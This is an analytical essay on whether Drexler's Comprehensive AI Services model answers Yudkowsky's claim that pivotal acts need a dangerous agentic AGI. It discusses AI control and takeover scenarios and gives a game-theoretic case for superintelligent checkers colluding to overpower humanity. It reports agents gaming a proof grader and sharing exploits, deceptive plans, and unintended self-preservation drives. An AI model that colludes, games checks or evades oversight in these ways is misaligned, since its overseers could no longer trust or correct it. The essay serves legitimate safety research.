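# Comprehensive AI Services as an objection to the claim that pivotal acts require agentic AGI

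## Yudkowsky's claim and Drexler's alternative

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence in which general intelligence is a property of a whole system of AI services, including the service of developing new services. No single machine has to be generally intelligent or have its own goals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on molecular nanotechnology, developed the model at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which published it in 2019.

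Drexler's model bears on a dispute about how humanity might survive artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system able to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a sufficiently powerful AGI to kill everyone because nobody knows how to align it, which at a minimum means making it do its work without killing us. In June 2022 he published some forty reasons for this in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". A few of the early ones address the proposal to build only safe AI and use it to protect the world from unsafe AI. Yudkowsky thinks this cannot work, because an AI able to stop everyone else from building unsafe AI would itself be powerful enough to be lethal. People usually imagine the protecting AI as an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals about the future state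 of the world. Drexler's model raises the possibility that a large collection of services could protect the world instead.

### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

Lethalities 5, 6 and 7 amount to one argument, though Yudkowsky mixes the steps with examples and jibes. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. Soon after one group becomes able to build an AI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to as well.
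2. Any one of them could do it, so somebody has to stop all of them.
3. Unaided humans cannot. The people who would have to be stopped do not want to be, and they are about as capable as the people who would stop them.
4. The task therefore needs cognition that can find plans humans could not have found.
5. Cognition that strong is not passively safe, meaning harmless even if nobody has aligned it.

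For the first step, Yudkowsky roughly estimates in Lethality 4 that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors can too. He does not derive this figure, but his argument depends only on the lead being short and at least one follower being careless. This is why he argues in Lethality 5 that building a weak system is not enough. He remarks that a sponge is very passively safe, but building one would not prevent Facebook AI Research, his standing example of a careless laboratory, from destroying the world six months later.

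In "AGI Ruin", a pivotal act is an action large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on. The term is older than the essay and was originally broader. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using it for events that settle a win or drastically raise the chance of one. The entry excludes curing cancer, because the research that leads to lethal AI would continue. Slowing that research by one percent would not qualify either, whereas preventing any further superintelligence, good or disastrous, would. Even a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is only a borderline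 case.

Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips on which AI developers train their models). He imagines nanomachines hunting down every one on Earth. He does not propose doing this, because the nanomachines would have to work in an extremely complicated open environment, which would make the system running them needlessly hard to align. He also thinks that every known pivotal act lies outside what people will currently discuss in public, so he chose an example that he could honestly disown. He uses it as a rough measure of the power that a real pivotal act would take, and calls it a mild overestimate. When someone offers a clever proposal for safe AI, he asks how one could use it to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He argues that the system will turn out to be either incapable of anything that large or no longer easy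 to align.

This test is useful, and many proposals fail it, but it measures only how much gets done. A thousand separate programs working under human direction could in principle score as high as a single mind, and the example doesn't show which of the two the job requires.

In Lethality 7, Yudkowsky claims that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning a pivotal act that people cannot do today without AI, but could do with an AI weak enough to be passively safe. He points out that nobody in his community has managed to name one, and he sees no reason to expect one, because it takes a lot of power to change the world so thoroughly that no other AGI can come into being. He allows that using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter would be safe enough, but says it would not stop anyone else from building AGI. In Lethality 30, he extends the term to the hope that an AGI might produce a world-saving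 plan that humans check before carrying it out. He argues that if humans can follow all the consequences of the plan, the AI is weaker than they are in that domain, and they did not need it.

The fifth step is the most open to question. Yudkowsky asserts it more than he derives it, and a failure to find counterexamples is only as informative as the search was broad. He thinks people could work out how to build a safe pivotal system with a hundred years and unlimited retries, so he isn't claiming that one is impossible in principle. His standard for success is also low, since he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal engineering task with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. But he denies that such a system would be safe by default. In Lethality 9 he compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which stays below the point of meltdown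 only because its operators actively maintain certain properties of the design. Such an AGI would be capable of killing everybody, and its builders must have succeeded in making it not do so.

### Drexler's model

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the tasks people want AI systems to perform, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft, or proving a theorem. An AI service is an AI system that performs such a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. It typically delivers bounded results, with bounded resources, in bounded time. A service can perform its task far better than humans can. Drexler calls such a system "superintelligent-level", a phrase that leaves open whether there is any mind or agent behind the performance.

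Drexler's main example is translation. A translation program takes in a string of text, returns another string, and is then finished. To translate well, it would need to know a great deal about the world, including psychology for novels, geophysics and chemistry for textbooks, and history and sport for newspapers. Drexler sees no limit to how much of this knowledge could be useful, and he thinks no amount of it would turn translation into a different task. Even with superhuman knowledge of chemistry, the program's only task would be to translate the text it was given. If its developers optimize it for both quality and efficiency, they push it to spend computation only on that text.

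The example draws on an argument about convergent instrumental goals, which are aims such as survival and resources that help with almost any long-term goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a wide range of AI systems would probably pursue them. Drexler recalls a version from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told only to play the best possible chess turns everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. But Drexler notes that Bostrom's reasoning assumes the agent's final goals concern the future, whereas a translator has no use for next year's resources. Since Bostrom also holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, Drexler concludes that a very intelligent system can have the goal of completing a small, finite task.

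The translation example persuasively shows that a bounded task gives a system no reason to seek power, but it doesn't show that a trained network has no tendency to do so. Drexler expects a wide range of tasks to resemble translation but leaves the extent of that range open, and stopping every dangerous AI project on Earth is a very different task from translating a sentence.

The model also separates developing a system from using it. Learning and doing are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely train a system and then release it as fixed software that need not keep learning. Drexler asks the reader to imagine a brilliant scientist whom a drug has left unable to form long-term memories. She could still solve problems, and everyone would still call her intelligent. A deployed service can likewise be intelligent without continuing to learn. Developers can gather experience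 from many copies at once, as makers of self-driving cars do, and use it to train a new version that they test before release, so the car never needs the ability to redesign itself.

That separation also applies to AI research. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than humans at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and later writers mostly pictured this as one agent rewriting its own code. Drexler expects the explosion, or something like it, without such an agent. He argues that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which is made up of human tasks. Those tasks are varied and only loosely connected (inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures, designing chips), and none of them requires universal competence. Systems that do them well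 speed up the production of better systems, so the improvement is recursive even though no component has to improve itself.

Drexler also argues that anyone able to build a self-improving AGI would first have had tools good enough to automate much of ordinary AI development. Those tools could supply whatever services people wanted, including new ones, so the practical reasons to build the AGI would be weak. He intends "comprehensive" in CAIS to cover as much as "general" in AGI, but with the generality spread across a set of services rather than contained in a single agent.

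Drexler offers the services model as both a description and a recommendation. He thinks that AI development in the late 2010s already looked like this model, and he urges developers to keep to it deliberately because it is safer. If developers drift toward agents, the description fails, but the recommendation may still be good advice. Drexler allows that people may still build dangerous agents. Services could make them easier to build, and he thinks AGI will probably arrive unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many people want it. He proposes that defenders use powerful services first, to make the world hard to attack.

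### An objection that came before the claim

Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence* in January 2019, more than three years before Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", so it was not a reply to that essay. He had circulated the text as a series of documents between December 2016 and November 2018, and presented the argument in a 2018 talk of the same title at a London conference. He was arguing against Bostrom's book and the assumptions of AI safety researchers at the time. CAIS becomes an objection to Lethality 7 only when someone applies it to Yudkowsky's claim and asks whether it supplies what he says does not exist.

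Yudkowsky and Drexler argued directly later in 2022, in the comments on an online forum. Yudkowsky asked what anyone planned to do with relatively weak AI systems that would keep stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler agreed that this was the key question but put "weak" in quotation marks. He wrote that systems Yudkowsky calls weak can still excel at engineering design, strategic planning and adversarial testing, as long as the tasks have limits on time and resources. He also objected to the term "superintelligences", arguing that intelligence is a property, like problem-solving capacity, and that the plural noun turns it into a thing. He kept to this view in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), which divides large undertakings into proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing, and leaves the choosing to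 humans with AI advisers.

### Weak, bounded and without goals

In Lethality 7, Yudkowsky claims that any system powerful enough to perform a pivotal act is also powerful enough to do harm. He does not mention agency there. Drexler could accept this claim, since his case for safety does not depend on systems being weak. He expects services to be safe because their tasks are bounded and because people can structure, test and check the systems that perform them.

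Being weak, being bounded and lacking goals are three separate properties of an AI system. A weak system could not do great harm whatever it attempted. A bounded system has a task that ends and limited resources for doing it. A system without goals does not choose its actions for their effect on how the future turns out. Google Maps, which Arbital lists as an AI that is perfectly safe but useless for pivotal acts, has all three properties, which may be why they are easy to confuse. Drexler's superhuman translator is bounded and has no goals, but it knows too much to count as weak.

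A system can also be bounded and still have goals. Yudkowsky had been writing about that combination before Drexler's documents began to circulate. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a "task-based AGI" as one that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can fulfil with bounded effort and resources. The running example in Yudkowsky (2016), *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, is a machine that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the reachable universe with pink cars. Yudkowsky thought such a machine might be easier to make safe than one pursuing long-term plans of its own, but he did not think that limiting the task would provide most of the safety. In *Limited AGI*, last updated in 2017, he grants that limited tasks may need only limited powers, but warns that gaining more power is useful in so many places that designers would have to block it in all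 of them. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* similarly warns that an enchanted broomstick with a properly limited chore might still contain a subprocess that tries to improve its memory efficiency as far as possible.

Being bounded and goal-free also doesn't make a service harmless. Drexler imagines a system calling on services that could synthesize neurotoxins for delivery in food, and he wants monitoring that would raise an alarm. Such a service could kill many people for whoever ordered the work, even if it had no goals of its own and finished on time and within budget.

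A pivotal act done through CAIS would not be a pivotal weak act, because the services would be strong and their safety would depend on limits and checks that people had to design and maintain. Yudkowsky describes something close to this in Lethality 9. Drexler's model does not contradict Lethality 7 as written, but it challenges the further idea that the strong system must be a dangerous agent. To defend that idea, Yudkowsky needs the additional premise that cognition good enough for the job brings goals with it, or at least abilities that nobody can confine to the task. Lethality 8, on why a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, is part of his case for this premise. Drexler does not consider the question settled either, since he sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe AGI agents.

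## How bounded services are meant to secure the world

Drexler expects some people to build dangerous agents whatever anyone recommends, so his security plan can't depend on everyone keeping to services. Chapter 32 of his Future of Humanity Institute report describes a world in which superintelligent agents exist, don't share our values, and still can't take over. A pivotal act such as burning all the GPUs would leave nobody able to build a dangerous AI, whereas Drexler would let such an AI exist and limit what it could do.

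### Capability and dominance

The plan relies on chapter 31's distinction between "superpowers" and "supercapabilities". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, economic production, technology development, strategic planning, hacking and social manipulation. An agent has one of these superpowers only if its capabilities in that area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by present standards. An AI that could find software flaws a thousand times faster than any human team would have a supercapability, but whether it also had a superpower would depend on the defenders' capabilities.

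This is a fair correction to the assumption that a superintelligent agent wins automatically, but it doesn't favor the defenders. Drexler grants that a developer who applies AI to AI research could quickly pull far ahead of its nearest rival, and that this lead could decide the world's future. His plan therefore needs what he calls unopposed preparation, a period when defenders have powerful services and no hostile superintelligent agent exists yet.

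### The four steps

Drexler starts from existing security arrangements, such as police, military intelligence, arms control and defensive weapons. One weakness is that nominally defensive systems can often be used to attack, and deterrence depends on offensive weapons. When one country arms itself for protection, its neighbors feel less safe and arm themselves too, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Drexler imagines superintelligent-level services providing impartial, purely defensive security that holds regardless of what hostile actors want.

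The work begins with a design contest in which some services (the red team) invent attacks and others (the blue team) design defenses against them. Drexler suggests running the contest in physical simulations whose assumptions about what is possible favor the attackers, while giving the defenders as large a resource advantage as they need. The contest should produce a survey of possible attacks, a set of defensive designs, and an account of the conditions under which those designs would block the attacks with a wide margin of safety.

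Drexler wants the search to be thorough enough to closely approximate what Bostrom calls "technological completion", roughly the point at which a civilization has developed every technology it could. The defenders would need to work out these technologies only on paper, but that is still an enormous requirement. Tilting the simulation toward attackers guards against underrating attacks the red team has thought of, but it does much less against kinds of attack nobody has thought of, and Drexler gives no test for when the search is complete. He also doesn't work through any specific attack, so a reader cannot judge how large an advantage the defenders would need.

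In the second step, defenders build the winning designs and deploy them before they need them, with more than enough equipment and computing power. This is an example of what Bostrom calls "differential technology development", which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Drexler thinks the available resources could be "literally astronomical", because a civilization as a whole can be expected to pursue convergent instrumental goals such as survival. But some particular person or institution has to pay for the system, run it, and get permission to operate it in countries that object. In Chapter 34, Drexler says only that automated AI research could be either centralized or spread among many organizations. Centralizing it might make control easier, while dividing complementary abilities among institutions might force them to be open with one another.

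The next step is surveillance, which Drexler wants to be "physically-oriented". The defenders collect enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the physical threat each untrustworthy actor could pose, using the worst cases from the design contest as a guide. They don't need to work out an AI's goals to do this. If inspectors can establish that a group cannot make more than a small quantity of some weapon, that limit holds however clever the group's AI is. Drexler does not say what the inspectors would watch or how closely. The method looks most promising for threats that need large factories or a lot of energy, and much less promising for threats like the food-borne neurotoxins in his own example, which might need only a small laboratory.

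Physical surveillance also misses some of Bostrom's superpowers. An inventory of factories would not reveal an agent that had talked the security system's operators into trusting it. On hacking, Drexler notes in a parenthesis that some operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, but he has no comparable answer to manipulation. His chapter is about agents that try to dominate the world by physical means.

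In the last step, enforcement, security services use the surveillance findings and the defenses from the design contest to forestall threats. In Drexler's view, crude measures might require strong interventions or tight limits on everyone's physical resources, while well-designed ones could presumably be milder. He wants measures to be as acceptable as possible in each situation, provided they remain effective worldwide. He doesn't specify the measures, who would order them, or what recourse a wrongly targeted group would have.

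Drexler calls all this an abstract sketch, "not a map of a road or a destination", and acknowledges that it raises questions about enforcement, law and constitutional order that he cannot explore. He still prefers it to the idea of a single AGI that takes control of the world and optimizes it for human values. He argues that nobody could define those values in a way most people would accept, and that trying to take control would provoke powerful actors to strike first. His own plan seems to risk a first strike too, because a government that learned of a rival's superintelligent-level security system would have to take the rival's word that it was purely defensive. Drexler hopes that powerful actors who dislike risk will see enough common interest to agree.

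### Dividing the design work

No single system has to plan this defense. In chapter 26, Drexler argues that superintelligent-level systems can safely provide design and planning services if developers divide the task among components and people choose among the results. For example, some components propose designs while others test them or look for faults.

People would not have to follow everything that passes between these components. In later forum comments, Drexler accepted that the models that generate and test proposals might communicate in ways no human can interpret. Human engineers already use design software because ordinary language is inadequate for the task. The finished plan should be easier to understand because it calls for concrete actions by particular agents, and evaluators can favor proposals whose explanations stand up to scrutiny.

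This only partly answers Lethality 30, where Yudkowsky argues that people cannot check a plan whose consequences they cannot follow. Each step of a plan may be clear, and the plan may still have an effect that no reader foresees. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who published a long response to "AGI Ruin" in June 2022, thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident on this point. In his experience, checking is much easier than inventing in almost every area of research and development. That is often true, but there are exceptions. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-color theorem for eleven years before someone found the flaw, and Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anyone. If the designer might be deceptive, people can choose only as well as their AI critics advise them, and the plan works only if those critics don't side with the designer.

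### One confined AGI or many services

In November 2022, Drexler posted an adapted chapter of the report on this problem and discussed it with Yudkowsky in the comments. Asked what weak systems could do against stronger ones, Drexler replied that the defense has the first move. It can use focused systems to develop and deploy "the physical basis for a defensively stable world", gather resources in advance, and restrict what future adversaries can get. Yudkowsky had asked what would "flip the tables", and Drexler answered that his plan was "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor", so that anything strong systems planned would have limited effect.

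Yudkowsky did not dispute that such a defense would be useful. He told Drexler that a single AGI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one use of it would be safer than many AIs that spy on one another. Its builders would try to make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. They would keep it ignorant of AI design, its programmers and all other minds, and attach an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about any of these. If the alarm went off, they should abandon the whole line of research, because if they only stopped that train of thought and carried on, they would die when a later one escaped detection. Yudkowsky considers even this approach doomed, though less so than the alternative.

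Yudkowsky's reason is that AIs have to think about deception to catch each other's deceptions. This is a serious objection to Drexler's first step, because a red team has to reason about adversaries to do its job, and that reasoning would constantly set off Yudkowsky's alarm.

But Yudkowsky's own proposal depends on finding a pivotal task that requires no thought about minds, and he declined to say which task he meant. Another commenter asked how anyone could know such a task exists. Yudkowsky answered that biology and physics give good reason to think advanced nanotechnology is possible. That doesn't settle whether one can design it and use it to stop every AI project without thinking about the people involved.

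The two proposals are more alike than they appear in the exchange. An AI that works on one engineering problem and knows nothing about people is fairly close to a service in Drexler's sense. Drexler also wants developers to withhold knowledge that a task does not need, and in chapter 30 of the Future of Humanity Institute report he suggests building general learning systems that leave out problematic knowledge and goals. The proposals differ on whether to add other AIs to check the one doing the work.

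### Whether the checkers would cooperate

Yudkowsky argues against adding more AIs by imagining twenty of them, all much smarter than the people supervising them. If all twenty would do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it is hubris to expect a clever human arrangement to prevent it. The AIs don't need to want the same things. Each can estimate how likely the others are to cooperate, and join in if the chance is high enough. People can't join this bargain because they can't predict the AIs well enough.

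Two AIs with conflicting goals might still collude. Suppose each values control of the future at 1 and any other outcome at 0. If they overpower humanity together and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of ½. If one exposes the plot and people shut down both, each gets 0, so both prefer the plot. The result changes only if their goals are exact opposites, so that a win for one is worth 1 to it and −1 to the other. The coin toss is then worth 0 on average, no better than shutdown. Yudkowsky accepts that one of two such AIs might have a reason to defect, but says that building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods provide.

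The calculation assumes that the AIs care about the long-term future. A service whose only goal is to find faults in the design it is given gains nothing from the coin toss. Drexler allows that the components may have undesirable goals and asks what would make it hard for them to act together, so his case does not depend on their being indifferent to the long-term future.

Drexler argues that collusion becomes harder as the number of systems grows, especially if a single defector can spoil it. It is also harder if the systems have different training histories and opposing objectives, can communicate only through a few channels, and know little about their wider circumstances. A system that answers one question and keeps no memory of it has little chance to build trust with others. He considers these conditions "quite natural to implement", since developers have ordinary reasons to use several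 designers, independent critics and fixed models.

He presents this as a reply to the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude. One kind of arrangement in which they don't is enough to refute that claim, so a critic who describes a different arrangement that fails has not answered him. Yudkowsky agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector, but he doubted that people could produce such a set with current training methods before the world ends, or that the defection would help humanity. He could believe that relatively weak AGIs would fail to cooperate, but asked what use they would be.

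Drexler is right about the logic, but a plan to secure the world also needs an arrangement that people can build and can tell is working. The researcher Adam Jermyn raised a similar objection with Drexler, using copies of one model as an example. He thought they were reasonably likely to collude in ways nobody yet knew how to prevent. Drexler replied that developers should treat copies as a single source of information and use different systems for different roles. They could also restrict communication between copies, or rerun a system from a saved state many times to see whether its answers change. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that a very capable deceiver might show no outward sign at all. AI inspectors, like human ones, would then need ways to look inside other AIs.

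Experiments with present-day agents offer some indirect evidence. In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described swarms of AI agents working on mathematical proofs, with an automatic grader and a shared library of accepted work. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 14 percent of the 100 agents cheated after the researchers told them not to. In one run described by tbreak, the agents solved 37 problems before one of them exploited the grader. Fake proofs then spread through the library and cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They audited the fakes, warned others, refused to take part, filed complaints and proposed better checks, but they had no means of enforcement and could not stop the cheating.

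These agents were copying a shortcut rather than plotting against people, and they were far weaker than the systems Yudkowsky has in mind. Still, so many whistleblowers are hard to reconcile with the idea that AIs automatically collude. The library violated Drexler's condition that communication be limited, and the cheating could succeed without every agent taking part. His proposal would need critics with the authority to block a result, or at least a way to report directly to someone with that authority.

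Whistleblowers do not always appear, either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a 2026 case in which agents shared exploits on a message board, and there is no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others. But the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that saw it may have been unusually willing to go along. Neither case involved the separate roles and restricted channels that Drexler recommends.

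### Whether the plan is itself a pivotal act

If Drexler's plan works, it is probably a pivotal act by the definition in "AGI Ruin", because an AI that cannot get past the defenses doesn't destroy the world. His remark about the table may suggest that the plan is something milder.

The plan also has to reach as far as a pivotal act would. If surveillance covers only most countries, a hostile agent can gather strength in the rest. The defenders therefore have to monitor every actor that might become dangerous and have the power to intervene. Drexler's forum reply goes further, since restricting the resources of "potential future adversaries" means acting before they have done anything wrong. This is close to Arbital's borderline example, a world government with a powerful monitoring regime.

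Under CAIS, many systems would share the work of securing the world over an extended period, with people making decisions along the way, and no single AI would need to understand or control the whole operation. But CAIS does not show that the world can manage without something on the scale Yudkowsky describes.

In his 2022 response, Christiano called the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because the risk can fall a great deal without any particular act being pivotal. Aligned AI systems could reduce the risk by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy" in the world, meaning the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He thinks searching for a single decisive act produces unrealistic ideas about the future and about what AI companies should do.

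The essay *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* takes a position between the two. It endorses Yudkowsky's explanation of why nobody has named a pivotal weak act, but argues that many institutions together could achieve a pivotal outcome without any one of them carrying out a pivotal act. This would require solving a great many coordination problems, and the essay does not predict that humanity will solve them. It favors the approach partly because a laboratory that plans to act alone makes its relations with other laboratories and militaries more dangerous. Drexler's plan would be an example of this approach if several governments and companies built the defenses together, rather than one leading developer imposing them.

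Yudkowsky can reply that lowering the risk is not enough when a single careless developer can still kill everyone. This reply is good if defenses remain weak and many developers can build a lethal system, but it becomes weaker as defenses improve, because each developer then needs a more powerful AI to do the same damage. Christiano's measures also have a practical advantage over Drexler's. Better alignment research helps even if nobody does anything else, whereas worldwide surveillance may not help at all if it misses one capable developer. Unlike Drexler, however, Christiano assumes that somebody has already aligned some AI systems.

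## Whether a service that capable is still only a service

Drexler's plan needs services that can out-design any attacker on Earth. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2022, doubted that anything able to do this would still be only a service. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he responded to an "Imaginary Eric" who wants to split the work among separate services, none with goals for the future. Soares argued that either the services lack what makes intelligence powerful, and so don't matter, or one of them contains enough AGI to bring back the whole alignment problem. He warned that his imaginary opponents might be cruder than the real people.

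The real Drexler would reject the first half, since his services are superintelligent-level and only their tasks are limited. The second half is harder to dismiss. Soares expects that at some point a system's abilities will start to generalize to many areas outside its training, while whatever kept it on task will not. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and compares it to humans inventing birth control after evolution had shaped them to reproduce. If this happens inside a service, having assigned it a narrow task will not contain it.

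Soares states the dilemma in a few lines without arguing for it. Many of the reasons for it appear in a conversation he moderated in September 2021 between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, about how hard alignment is. Ngo was the more optimistic of the two.

### The danger in the search

Yudkowsky thinks of hard problems as searches for actions whose results score highly by some measure. He thinks a strong enough search is dangerous whatever is doing the searching. He imagines a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. It has no mind or desires, but if building nanomachines that kill the programmers would lead to more paperclips, it may well emit the instructions for building them.

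Ngo tried to separate planning from acting by imagining a system that only writes plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans, and why it should matter that a human carried them out. A superintelligence that designs nanomachines is no safer if a person retypes its DNA sequences into an email to a laboratory. Ngo then proposed a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, because such a planner would not be optimizing our own universe. But anyone could give it the actual world as its hypothetical, and it would then be dangerous without any internal change.

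Yudkowsky is right that a plan does not become safe because a person executes it. How much this weakens Drexler's argument depends on what the search covers. If a service searches for bridge designs that stand up in a simulation, and the simulation contains no building inspector, a design cannot score higher by fooling one. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he described a system that reasons about causes within one preprogrammed domain, in a separate part of its architecture, but he couldn't see a pivotal act for which that would be enough.

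*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, applies the argument to an oracle, a system that only answers questions. Suppose a user asks it how to cure cancer. Most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, so a user who requests a hundred plans shouldn't expect half of them to be reasonable. In a comment, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster through proving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. He asked why curing cancer would be dangerous if those tasks are not. Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a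 task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Ngo found that sensible but asked why the line between safe and dangerous tasks should fall at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times as much, and nobody in the discussion could tell him.

### Red cars, blue cars and Einstein

In Lethality 8 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky argues that the methods an AI learns for problems we want solved will also work on problems we would rather it left alone. For example, a system trained to drive red cars very well will also be able to drive blue ones. In the 2021 conversation, he supported this with human evolution. People have a visual cortex but no car-design cortex, so they design cars using abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as chipping stone handaxes and dealing with other people.

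Ngo replied that human abilities may go together for reasons that don't apply to AI. Our ancestors had to survive all day in a harsh environment, and evolution rewarded them for gaining power over one another but hardly optimized them for science. A system trained to answer questions would have had much less practice at seeking power, so it might reach Einstein's level in science well before it was any good at taking over the world. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, could already do some reasoning without being very agentic. Ngo also imagined a system that handles a few hours of experiments brilliantly but loses track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to work for that long.

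Yudkowsky accepted several of these points about evolution. But he thought that people who don't know what scientific skill and power-seeking have in common will overestimate how much they can increase one without getting the other. He also doubted that training a system on short tasks would keep it limited to short tasks. As he remembered it, researchers had trained one language model with an attention window of about 380 tokens (the small chunks of text such models read), and it then worked with 4,000.

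The car example is not enough to support Soares's dilemma. A system that can drive blue cars may never try to, and Yudkowsky says that one could perhaps align a system to refuse. So Lethality 8 gives good reason to think that a very capable service could do many things outside its task, but not that it would try to do them. For that second claim, Yudkowsky relies on his view of search.

### The plan-maker and the plan-executor

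Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, published a summary of Drexler's report in January 2019. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked why someone couldn't build an AGI agent simply by connecting a few services. Shah replied that the result would lack an agent's long-term goals. He described a plan-maker that thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and a plan-executor that takes a plan in progress and carries out the next step. Each is a service because it is bounded. Together they would be generally intelligent, but Shah claimed that they would have no convergent instrumental goals.

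Dai asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. The planner might stop after an hour and still return a plan that causes human extinction and includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Dai imagined a user in a hurry who had removed the features that make plans readable and optimized the plans for direct execution by machines.

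Shah conceded that he had said the wrong thing. The instrumental goals would still exist, he said, but "one level up", in the plan rather than in the service that wrote it. He thought this made the problem easier, though he couldn't fully explain why. A user can ask the plan-maker to interpret a request pragmatically instead of maximizing some outcome, and people can inspect the plan before it is carried out. A single agent trained as a whole to pursue one goal may have no separate plan to inspect, and it may resist attempts to change its goal.

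Another participant in the discussion suggested that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a request and would have people divide it into narrower ones. That is probably right, but it shows that "bounded" can mean two things. A limit on the plan-maker's running time restricts its computation but not the future events by which it judges plans, so an hour of computing can produce a plan that takes thirty years. Drexler's case against convergent instrumental goals requires a limit on those events, while his definition of a service guarantees only a limit on computation. Shah's remedy works if people keep plans readable and read them, but Dai's builder in a hurry would skip that step, so the safety of the pair depends on how people use it.

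### Where goals would come from

In Chapter 19 of his report, Drexler argues that the second kind of limit comes naturally, because practical tasks end, and so do the tasks of running the system, such as asking users what they want, choosing and configuring services, supplying resources and monitoring quality. He expects the whole collection to drift toward survival, more resources and better technology, because useful systems stay in operation and attract investment. He calls such drifts "tropisms", after the way plants grow toward light, and thinks calling them a will would be like saying the economy has one. Like an economy, the collection could still do damage through these drifts without planning to deceive its inspectors.

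*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) extends the argument from tasks to training. Evolution selects whole organisms, and an organism that fails to preserve itself leaves no descendants, so every animal ability developed to serve survival. AI developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures for task performance, not for the system's own survival. Drexler argues that this produces "responsive agency" by default, in which a system applies intelligence to a task when someone asks. He adds to his earlier point about Bostrom that instrumental goals follow only when a system acts on final goals, rather than merely reasoning about them.

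Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text by and about people who want to stay alive and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context elicits them. Reinforcement learning, in which a system acts in an environment and receives rewards for success, can also produce goal-directed behavior. He regards these as risks that arise under particular conditions and that developers can address, unlike a survival drive that underlies everything a system does.

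Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the assumption that developers get only what they select for. In the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, takes whatever mechanism most easily improves performance, even if that builds unintended drives into the machine. On this account, self-preservation could appear without anyone rewarding it, as part of a mechanism that does well in training. Drexler's comparison with evolution is good evidence that AI systems won't be much like animals, but it doesn't rule out unintended drives of this kind.

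In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version applies his reasoning about collusion to dangerous autonomy in general. By that reasoning, a few architectures without dangerous autonomy would be enough to refute his opponents. But Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that much of his concern was about what happens first, with methods resembling modern machine learning.

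### Holding the strong component to a specification

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher better known as davidad, accepted the second half of Soares's dilemma. In his "open agency architecture", one component does contain enough AGI to be dangerous. This component does the engineering in the second step, after people and AI systems have written a formal model of the relevant part of the world and formal specifications of what the engineering should achieve. The component may have any level of capability, and may even have goals of its own, as long as its work passes model-checking, an automatic test of whether a design satisfies a specification.

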